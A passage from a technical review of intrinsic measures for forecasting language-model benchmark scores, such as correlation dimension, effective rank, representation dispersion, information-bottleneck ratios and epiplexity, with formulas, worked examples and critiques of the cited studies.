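The theory also predicts that the information a window of $C$ bytes gives about the next $C$ bytes grows as $C^{1-\eta}$. The measured growth implied values of $\eta$ about 0.06 higher than those measured directly, which is reasonable agreement. Code and formal proofs in the Lean language did not follow a power law. On code, the saving stayed level until the context reached about a kilobyte, then declined. So although code had the highest $H$ of any text in the 2024 study, its dependence on distant text does not have the simple form found in prose. The two measures are not interchangeable,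 because $H$ describes how hard-to-predict passages cluster, while $\eta$ describes how much earlier text helps.

Lufkin and colleagues used two Llama and two Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The most relevant result for a forecaster is that the larger models had a lower loss at every context length but a curve of much the same shape. BPB measures the level of the curve. If its shape depends mostly on the language and not on the model, an exponent that describes the shape can do little to distinguish good models from bad ones. Lufkin and colleagues did not compare the exponent with benchmark scores.

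### Correlation dimension

$H$ uses one number per token, the log-probability the model gave to the token that came next. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, used the model's whole prediction at each position, a vector $x_t$ of log-probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. Two positions are close if the model predicts nearly the same probabilities for the next token at both, as it might at the start of two similar clauses. The text between them could then, in principle, be skipped without much effect on what follows.

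The measure counts how many pairs of positions lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other,

$$C(\varepsilon) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert < \varepsilon\},$$

where $N$ is the number of positions and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for a pair within the distance and 0 otherwise. The correlation dimension $d$ is the exponent in $C(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^d$. If the points lay along a line, halving the distance would leave half the pairs. If they filled a plane, it would leave a quarter. With $d = 6.5$, it leaves about one in 90. A higher dimension means that the model's predictions vary in more independent ways and return to the same place less often.

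On 60 long articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average dimension settled near 6.5 as models' perplexity improved. Randomly shuffled text scored above 10, program code about 5, and short strings repeated many times below 2.5. The measure needs little computation beyond a perplexity test, and storing each parameter in 4 bits changed it by less than 3% on average. Like BPB, it can't be computed for closed models, because it requires full access to the model's probabilities.

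Convergence makes the dimension a stable description of text but less useful for ranking models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average dimension rose only from 5.88 at 0.5 billion parameters to 6.32 at 32 billion, while the dimension of individual articles ranged from 3.3 to 8.3 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Two good models will therefore have nearly the same average dimension, and a slightly different choice of articles could reverse their order.

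During pretraining, the dimension changed in three phases while perplexity kept falling. It dropped quickly as the model learned which tokens tend to follow each other, rose as the model began to use longer context, and then slowly declined. Du and Tanaka-Ishii interpret the decline as the model generalising by compressing its context. They saw all three phases only in the Pythia family, which has published checkpoints from early in training, and confirmed only the last phase in other families.

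In the two smallest Pythia models they studied, however, the dimension jumped to about 8 near the end of training, and at the same time the models got worse at repeating a sequence of symbols from the prompt. This is the most promising result for a forecaster, because it links the measure to the loss of a specific ability. But it comes from two very small models, and an evaluator would want to know whether BPB on the same text also worsened.

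The evidence on hallucination is more limited. Du and Tanaka-Ishii asked seven models to continue a long list of obscure theologians from one encyclopedia article. The five models with a dimension below 5 on that article mostly invented names, and the two with higher values, Falcon3-7B and Falcon3-10B, recalled real ones. But the difference between the groups can be as small as one name. In the published answers, Falcon3-7B gave three names from the true list and counts as recalling, while Qwen2.5-32B gave two and counts as hallucinating.

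Du and Tanaka-Ishii came closest to forecasting benchmark performance in an experiment with eight models, most of them tuned for chat. Each model continued a list of random names, and the dimension of the text it wrote had a rank correlation of 0.952 with its score on HelloEval, a test of writing long text. Model size accounts for some of this correlation. The two largest models ranked highest on both measures, and parameter count alone has a rank correlation of about 0.74 with HelloEval scores. Du and Tanaka-Ishii did not test whether the dimension predicts accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU or GSM8K, or whether it improves predictions based on BPB.

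Its best-supported use is in detecting bad output. GPT-4o wrote normal, repetitive, incoherent and bland answers to 20 general prompts, and Falcon3-10B then read them:

| Type of answer | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

All three kinds of bad answer had a lower dimension than normal answers, while perplexity fell for two kinds and rose for the third. A single threshold on the dimension could therefore catch all three, which no single threshold on perplexity could do.

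Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, tracked the dimension while models generated text and found that it fell as the models became stuck in loops. Weakening the most persistent patterns in the model's stored context raised the share of runs that avoided this collapse from 8% to 56% at one low-randomness setting.

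## Adding measures of a model's internal representations

BPB depends only on the probabilities a model outputs. Several research groups have looked for more information in the vectors from which the model computes those probabilities. Some of their measures correlate with benchmark scores, but there is little evidence that any improves a forecast that already uses BPB. In the largest controlled experiment, the best-known measure, effective rank, mostly reflected the training settings.

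### Hidden states and the unembedding matrix

A language model represents each token it reads as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector in every layer. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state, $h$, using the unembedding matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with $h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

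$$p = \operatorname{softmax}(Wh).$$

The measures in this section mostly describe how far apart the hidden states or the rows of $W$ are and how many directions they spread across.

Different geometries can produce the same predictions. Adding one vector $c$ to every row of $W$ changes every token's score by the same amount, $c \cdot h$. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the model's probabilities, BPB and benchmark answers stay the same, but the rows now point in more similar directions. Geometry can still be a useful sign of a good model if good models tend to develop a particular kind. Like flatness, it may also matter more after fine-tuning or compression, which change the parameters.

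### Effective rank by hand

Any matrix acts along a set of independent directions, and its singular values $\sigma_k$ give the strength of each one. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero. In a trained model this is usually all of them, even if most are tiny. Effective rank takes their relative sizes into account:

$$R = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

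If a matrix has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy of these shares is 1.213 nats, so the effective rank is $e^{1.213} = 3.36$. The table compares this matrix with two others that also have an ordinary rank of 4.

| Singular values | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4.00 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 3.36 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 1.18 |

Published figures are not always comparable. A version called RankMe uses the eigenvalues of the hidden states' covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squared singular values. Squaring gives the largest direction more weight, so the matrix in the second row would have a RankMe of only 2.28. Some researchers also divide the result by its maximum possible value, which turns 3.36 into 0.84.

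### How much of its input a model keeps

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, treat training as lossy compression, in which a model keeps what helps it predict and discards the rest. They draw on the information bottleneck, a theory of how much information about an input $X$ a representation $Z$ has to keep in order to predict an output $Y$. An ideal representation minimises

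$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. Conklin and colleagues call $I(X;Z)$ complexity and $I(Y;Z)$ expressivity.

To estimate them, they need the entropy of the hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions. They use a method called soft entropy. It scales each hidden state to length 1 and compares it with 100 random points on the unit sphere. A softmax over the cosines of the angles between them, divided by a temperature, assigns the hidden state partly to each point, with most of the weight on the closest. Averaging these assignments over many tokens gives a probability $\hat z_{l,i}$ for each point $i$ in layer $l$. The entropy of the whole model, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is then

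$$\mathcal{H}(Z) = -\frac{1}{L \ln n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat z_{l,i} \ln \hat z_{l,i},$$

with $L$ layers and $n = 100$ points. Repeating the calculation on just the hidden states that share an input $x$ gives $\mathcal{H}(Z \mid x)$, and complexity is the average reduction in entropy:

$$I(X;Z) = \mathcal{H}(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\,\mathcal{H}(Z \mid x).$$

Expressivity uses the same formula but groups hidden states by the text that follows. Almost every long context occurs only once, so the main comparison uses a single token to group hidden states, the current token for complexity and the next token for expressivity.

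Suppose the entropy of all the hidden states is 0.90. If the entropy averages 0.80 among states with the same current token, complexity is 0.10. If it averages 0.84 among states with the same next token, expressivity is 0.06. The ratio of expressivity to complexity, which Conklin and colleagues call optimality, is 0.6. A ratio close to 1 means that nearly everything the model keeps about the input helps predict what comes next. The ratio is guaranteed not to exceed 1 only if $X$ is the model's whole input, and a few of the estimates based on four-token sequences seem to exceed it.

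They followed the OLMo 2 models through pretraining. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, expressivity rose first, and then the models slowly discarded information about the input. This second stage began roughly when the 7-billion-parameter model's loss levelled off. The one-billion-parameter version completed the first stage but then drifted slowly away from the limit.

They also compared 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, BBH, the hardest MATH problems, GPQA, MuSR (reasoning about short stories) and IFEval (following precise instructions, such as word limits). They measured complexity and expressivity on 10,000 samples of C4, without using any text from the benchmarks. They also measured preference information, which is how much information the hidden states contain about whether an answer was the one raters preferred. For this measure, they used pairs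 of answers to the same prompt.

| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

With 47 models, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.7. The ratio was related to results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not to IFEval, where the correlation was 0.07. Preference information had a correlation of 0.39 with IFEval.

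Model size could account for part of both results, especially since the smallest OLMo 2 model was the one that failed to compress. Conklin and colleagues calculated partial correlations that control for parameter count, but their discussion relies on the uncorrected figures. As a hypothetical example, if the logarithm of parameter count correlated at 0.6 with the scores and 0.5 with each measure, the partial correlation would be 0.32 for the ratio and 0.66 for preference information.

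Post-training may be another confounder for preference information. It raised preference information consistently in the Llama models and in Gemma 3, and it also improves some benchmark scores directly. The preference data often favoured correct answers over incorrect ones, so the measure may partly reflect how well a model distinguishes the two. That would make it useful for forecasting, but more like a benchmark than a measure of a general property of the model's representations.

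The study didn't use BPB as a baseline. It compared the ratio with loss only over the training of a single model, so we can't tell from it whether the ratio would improve a forecast for the 47 models. The ratio's correlation of 0.52 is well below the roughly 0.93 that Huang and colleagues found for bits per character, but they used different models and benchmarks, and tested only base models. A measure of representations might be most useful for post-trained models, whose BPB on ordinary text is harder to interpret.

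### Phases that the loss does not show

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found that geometry can change direction during pretraining while the loss keeps falling. They ran saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Pythia models on 15,000 sequences of web text and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sequence. They then calculated RankMe and a second measure, α-ReQ, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ shrink from the largest to the smallest:

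$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is a hundredth. A high α therefore goes with a low RankMe.

Both families went through the same three phases. First, while the learning rate was still rising, the hidden states collapsed onto a few directions. RankMe then grew two- to threefold, in a phase that Li and colleagues call entropy-seeking. In the last phase, which they call compression-seeking, RankMe fell as the variation became concentrated in the strongest directions. The OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training. The correlation dimension had changed in a similar way in Pythia.

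The phases coincided with changes in what the models could do. In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Li and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those of a simple predictor that looks up the longest matching string in the training data. Agreement peaked near the end of the expansion, which suggests that the models were learning short, common phrases. Accuracy on the science questions in SciQ rose through both later phases, while accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during the compression.

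A small mathematical model may explain the pattern. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss, using some classes that were much more common than others and fewer dimensions than classes. The classifier separated the common classes first, then used more and more of the available space. To separate the rare classes, it had to reuse directions that were already strong, and its effective rank fell. Removing either the class imbalance or the limit on dimensions left only a steady expansion. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension.

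RankMe rises and then falls during training, so the same value can occur both early and late, when the model's scores are very different. To use it for prediction, a forecaster would also need to know which phase the model was in. A sudden rise in TriviaQA scores during training doesn't mean that loss can't predict them, since they closely tracked loss in the models that Du, Zeng and colleagues trained.

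Another experiment raises doubts about effective rank itself. Li and colleagues removed all but the ten strongest directions from the hidden states, and SciQ accuracy fell from 83.8% to 22.5% for Pythia-1B and from 97.0% to 15.5% for OLMo 2 7B. Removing the strongest directions instead did little harm. They take this as a reason to use measures based on all the eigenvalues, such as RankMe. But RankMe weights each direction by its share of the variance, and the experiment suggests that this share is a poor predictor of how much the direction affects the model's answers.

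The geometry changed again after pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RankMe rose during supervised fine-tuning and during training on human preferences, and fell during reinforcement learning. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems from a mathematics competition than it had before if given 16 attempts at each, but fewer if given 256. Lower effective rank may therefore indicate that a model has a narrower range of solutions. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. A developer can measure the range of solutions directly by sampling many answers.

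### How far apart the hidden states lie

The average distance between hidden states is a simpler measure. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, define dispersion as the average cosine distance over all pairs of texts,

$$\bar D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left[1 - \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}\right],$$

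where $h_i$ is the hidden state at the end of text $i$, usually from the last layer. If every hidden state points the same way, dispersion is 0. If they are all at right angles, it is 1.

In one study, researchers sorted 100,000 passages of 512 tokens by perplexity and divided them into groups. The groups with lower perplexity had more widely spread hidden states, a pattern that held in the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families and on several kinds of text. Averaging within groups hides the variation between individual passages. More importantly for a forecaster, the study compares passages processed by the same model, so it doesn't show that models with more widely spread hidden states are better.

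The researchers sorted questions by whether a model had answered them correctly, then drew sets of 100 in which the share of correct answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Sets with a higher share had greater dispersion. The ICLR 2026 abstract describes this as predicting accuracy in new domains, but the full paper claims only that dispersion ranks questions by relative difficulty, and says it is not a calibrated forecast of accuracy. The result could also depend on the choice of questions. If a model's mistakes on MMLU are mostly in a few subjects, the questions it gets wrong will resemble each other, which alone could lower their dispersion.

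To choose between models, they used a different quantity, the dispersion gap, which needs only the unembedding matrix. For a set $T$ of tokens that matter to a task, such as digits for mathematics, and a set $\bar T$ of everyday words, it is

$$G = \text{within}(T) + \text{between}(T, \bar T),$$

the average distance among the rows for the task's tokens plus their average distance from the rows for everyday words. The calculation doesn't require running the model at all. It put nine Qwen models in exactly the right order on MATH, and CodeLlama ahead of Llama 2 on HumanEval at both 7 and 13 billion parameters.

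This result is remarkable for a measure that takes so little compute, but size and specialised training would already suggest much of the same ranking. One would expect a 14-billion-parameter model to do better at mathematics than a 1.5-billion-parameter one from the same family, and CodeLlama to do better at programming than Llama 2. The main results don't include BPB on mathematical text or code as a baseline. The researchers recommend the gap only as a coarse first filter for models that share a family and a tokenizer.

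They also tried to increase dispersion directly, which gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. They trained GPT-2 small with an extra loss term that rewarded spreading out its hidden states. After 1,000 steps on Wikipedia text, the extra term lowered perplexity from 111.3 to 108.2 at the highest learning rate they tried and from 83.0 to 82.0 at the lowest. The learning rate mattered far more than the extra term. The gains were larger when the training data mixed Wikipedia and code, with Wikipedia perplexity falling from 171.7 to 158.8 at the highest learning rate. All these models were very early in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit lasts.

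### A controlled test with 108 models

Models from different developers differ in too many ways to show what causes a difference in geometry. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, therefore trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) on 8 to 128 billion tokens of The Pile. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences processed before each update), weight decay, the learning rate and how far it fell by the end of training.

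The smallest Pythia models get worse late in training, and earlier researchers had blamed a collapse in the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. To test this, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with the same configuration as the Pythia model of that size, except for one difference in how its layers were arranged. Its effective rank did not collapse and its loss did not rise. When they trained it on only 8 billion tokens with a small batch size, its effective rank fell substantially but its loss still did not rise, so low effective rank is not enough to cause the problem.

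Across all 108 models, those with higher effective rank did tend to have lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Some models with 28 million parameters had nearly the same loss even though their effective ranks differed by a factor of two. The training settings explain many of these cases:

- A larger batch size consistently raised effective rank. The loss improved at first and then got worse.
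- Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, but the smallest models had their lowest loss with weak weight decay.
- Keeping the learning rate higher at the end of training raised both effective rank and loss.
- Training on more tokens raised effective rank and lowered loss, which helps explain the overall correlation. In this comparison, however, the runs with more tokens also had larger batches, so it can't separate the two effects.

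Kulkarni and colleagues tested two other measures. One is average cosine similarity, which is simply one minus dispersion. The other, isotropy, compares the directions that the rows $w_i$ of the unembedding matrix favour least and most:

$$I(W) = \frac{\min_c Z(c)}{\max_c Z(c)}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_i e^{c \cdot w_i},$$

where $c$ runs over the eigenvectors of $W^\top W$. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with loss on text from The Pile, before and after controlling for the training settings. The last column shows how much more of the variation in loss the measure explained on models left out of the fit, once the prediction already used model size, computation and number of tokens.

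| Measure | Correlation with loss | After controls | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.26 | 0.3% |
| Cosine similarity, unembedding matrix | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.4% |
| Isotropy, unembedding matrix | −0.25 | −0.34 | 0.2% |
| Effective rank, hidden states | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.2% |
| Cosine similarity, hidden states | 0.39 | −0.12 | 0.4% |

Without any controls, higher cosine similarity between hidden states was associated with higher loss, which agrees with the dispersion study. This association almost disappeared after controlling for the training settings.

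As with model size, controlling for training settings would hide a real effect if larger batches lowered the loss by raising effective rank. But effective rank kept rising at the largest batch sizes, where the loss was getting worse, so it can't fully explain how batch size affects the loss. The last column shows that knowing a model's geometry would have added less than half a percentage point even for someone who knew its size and training data but not its batch size or weight decay.

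However, when Kulkarni and colleagues adjusted for size and data using a fitted Chinchilla formula instead of a straight line, the correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.74, slightly stronger than with no adjustment. They interpret this as evidence that effective rank tracks variation in loss that size and data don't explain. It could also mean that the formula fitted poorly because the training settings varied so much. Either way, the stronger correlation did not lead to better predictions on the models left out of the fit.

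Ordinary loss was a much better predictor of how the models would do on unfamiliar text. Loss on The Pile had a nearly linear relationship with loss on code in 100 programming languages. Adding effective rank to size, computation and tokens made predictions of the code loss slightly worse. After fine-tuning on Python code, neither effective rank nor pretraining loss was reliable.

Effective rank was most informative when the researchers compressed the models by quantization. Among the smallest models, those with the lowest effective rank degraded most, and some went from a low loss to a very high one. A very low effective rank may therefore be a useful warning for anyone planning to compress a small model, although the relation was inconsistent at 75 million parameters.

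### Small models and large ones

The models in this experiment were very small. Their hidden dimension ranged from 64 to 768, compared with 5,120 in OLMo 2 32B, and they had to predict a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Geometry may behave differently in so few dimensions. Conklin and colleagues found that the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters compressed their representations, while the one-billion-parameter version did not. Kulkarni and colleagues say that their results may not extend to larger models, and they did not examine the hidden states of earlier layers.

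The studies of larger models include models that people actually use, but they cannot separate geometry from the many choices made in building each model. The 47 models in the information-bottleneck comparison came from different developers, who presumably used different batch sizes and amounts of weight decay. If those settings affect geometry in large models as they do in small ones, part of the 0.52 correlation may reflect training choices that happen to go with good scores.

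Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that RankMe had begun to fall by late training in the larger Pythia models, including the one with 6.9 billion parameters. Conklin and colleagues concluded that the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding its representations at the end of training. Both conclusions may be right, because RankMe describes how evenly the hidden states vary across directions, while Conklin and colleagues measured how much information the hidden states contain about nearby tokens. But a developer would get a different answer about whether the model had finished expanding its representations, depending on the measure used.

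The main gap is that neither study tested whether these measures improve on BPB's predictions of benchmark scores. Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for confounders carefully but predicted only losses. Their results show that geometry is a poor substitute for loss, but leave open whether it could explain why two models with the same loss have different benchmark scores. Conklin and colleagues predicted benchmark scores but did not use BPB as a baseline. The evidence that these measures add to BPB is therefore even weaker than the evidence for the Hurst exponent, which showed a small apparent gain over BPB.

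### Separating structure from noise

A text can have a high BPB because it has complicated patterns that the model has only partly learned, or because it is random. BPB doesn't distinguish between these causes, though a forecaster might want to. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to separate them using epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from a dataset.

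The definition imagines sending someone a dataset $X$ in two parts, a program that predicts the data and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, the best one minimises the total length:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\}.$$

Epiplexity is the length of that program, $|P^*|$. The remaining bits, $\mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, are the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to an observer with that much computation. A document that repeats one phrase has little of either. A file of random passwords has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program can do much better than guessing. Well-written code has a lot of both.

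The time limit matters because some data only looks random. A short program can generate a long string of pseudorandom digits, so the string would count as simple under a measure with no limit on computation, even though a language model trained on it would learn nothing. Finzi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, such a string has nearly maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer limited to a practical amount of computation.

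Nobody can search through every possible program, so they use neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into them. Counting the parameters would give far too high a figure for a large model trained on little data. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss,

$$|P^*| \approx \sum_{i=1}^{M} (\ell_i - \ell_M),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss in bits per token when the model reaches training token $i$, and $\ell_M$ is the loss at the end. Here are three invented datasets of a million tokens each:

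| Data | Average loss during training | Final loss | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase repeated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 50,000 bits |
| Random passwords | 12.0 | 12.0 | about 0 |
| Program code | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2,000,000 bits |

The repeated phrase has by far the lowest final loss, but the model learned most from the code. A badly chosen learning rate could also enlarge the area by making the loss fall slowly. Finzi and colleagues therefore look for the model size, number of training tokens and other settings that give the shortest total description for each amount of computation.

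The more rigorous estimate comes from training a student model on text generated by a teacher model and adding up the differences between the two models' predictions during training. The sum is the length of an actual code for the student, but it is harder to calculate. The simpler estimate is usually larger, though the two generally rank datasets similarly.

Epiplexity is a property of a dataset for a given amount of computation, whereas BPB is normally used to compare models on the same text, so epiplexity is most relevant to choosing training data. Finzi and colleagues report that it tracks performance on new tasks and helps explain why pretraining on text transfers more widely than pretraining on images. In some experiments, reordering the same data raised both epiplexity and performance on new tasks, even though the training loss was worse.

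The measure is not offered as a forecast for particular tasks, because it measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is relevant. A model may learn a lot from a large collection of chess games, but very little of it would help with medical questions. Answer BPB is more directly relevant to a given benchmark because it is calculated on the benchmark's own answers.
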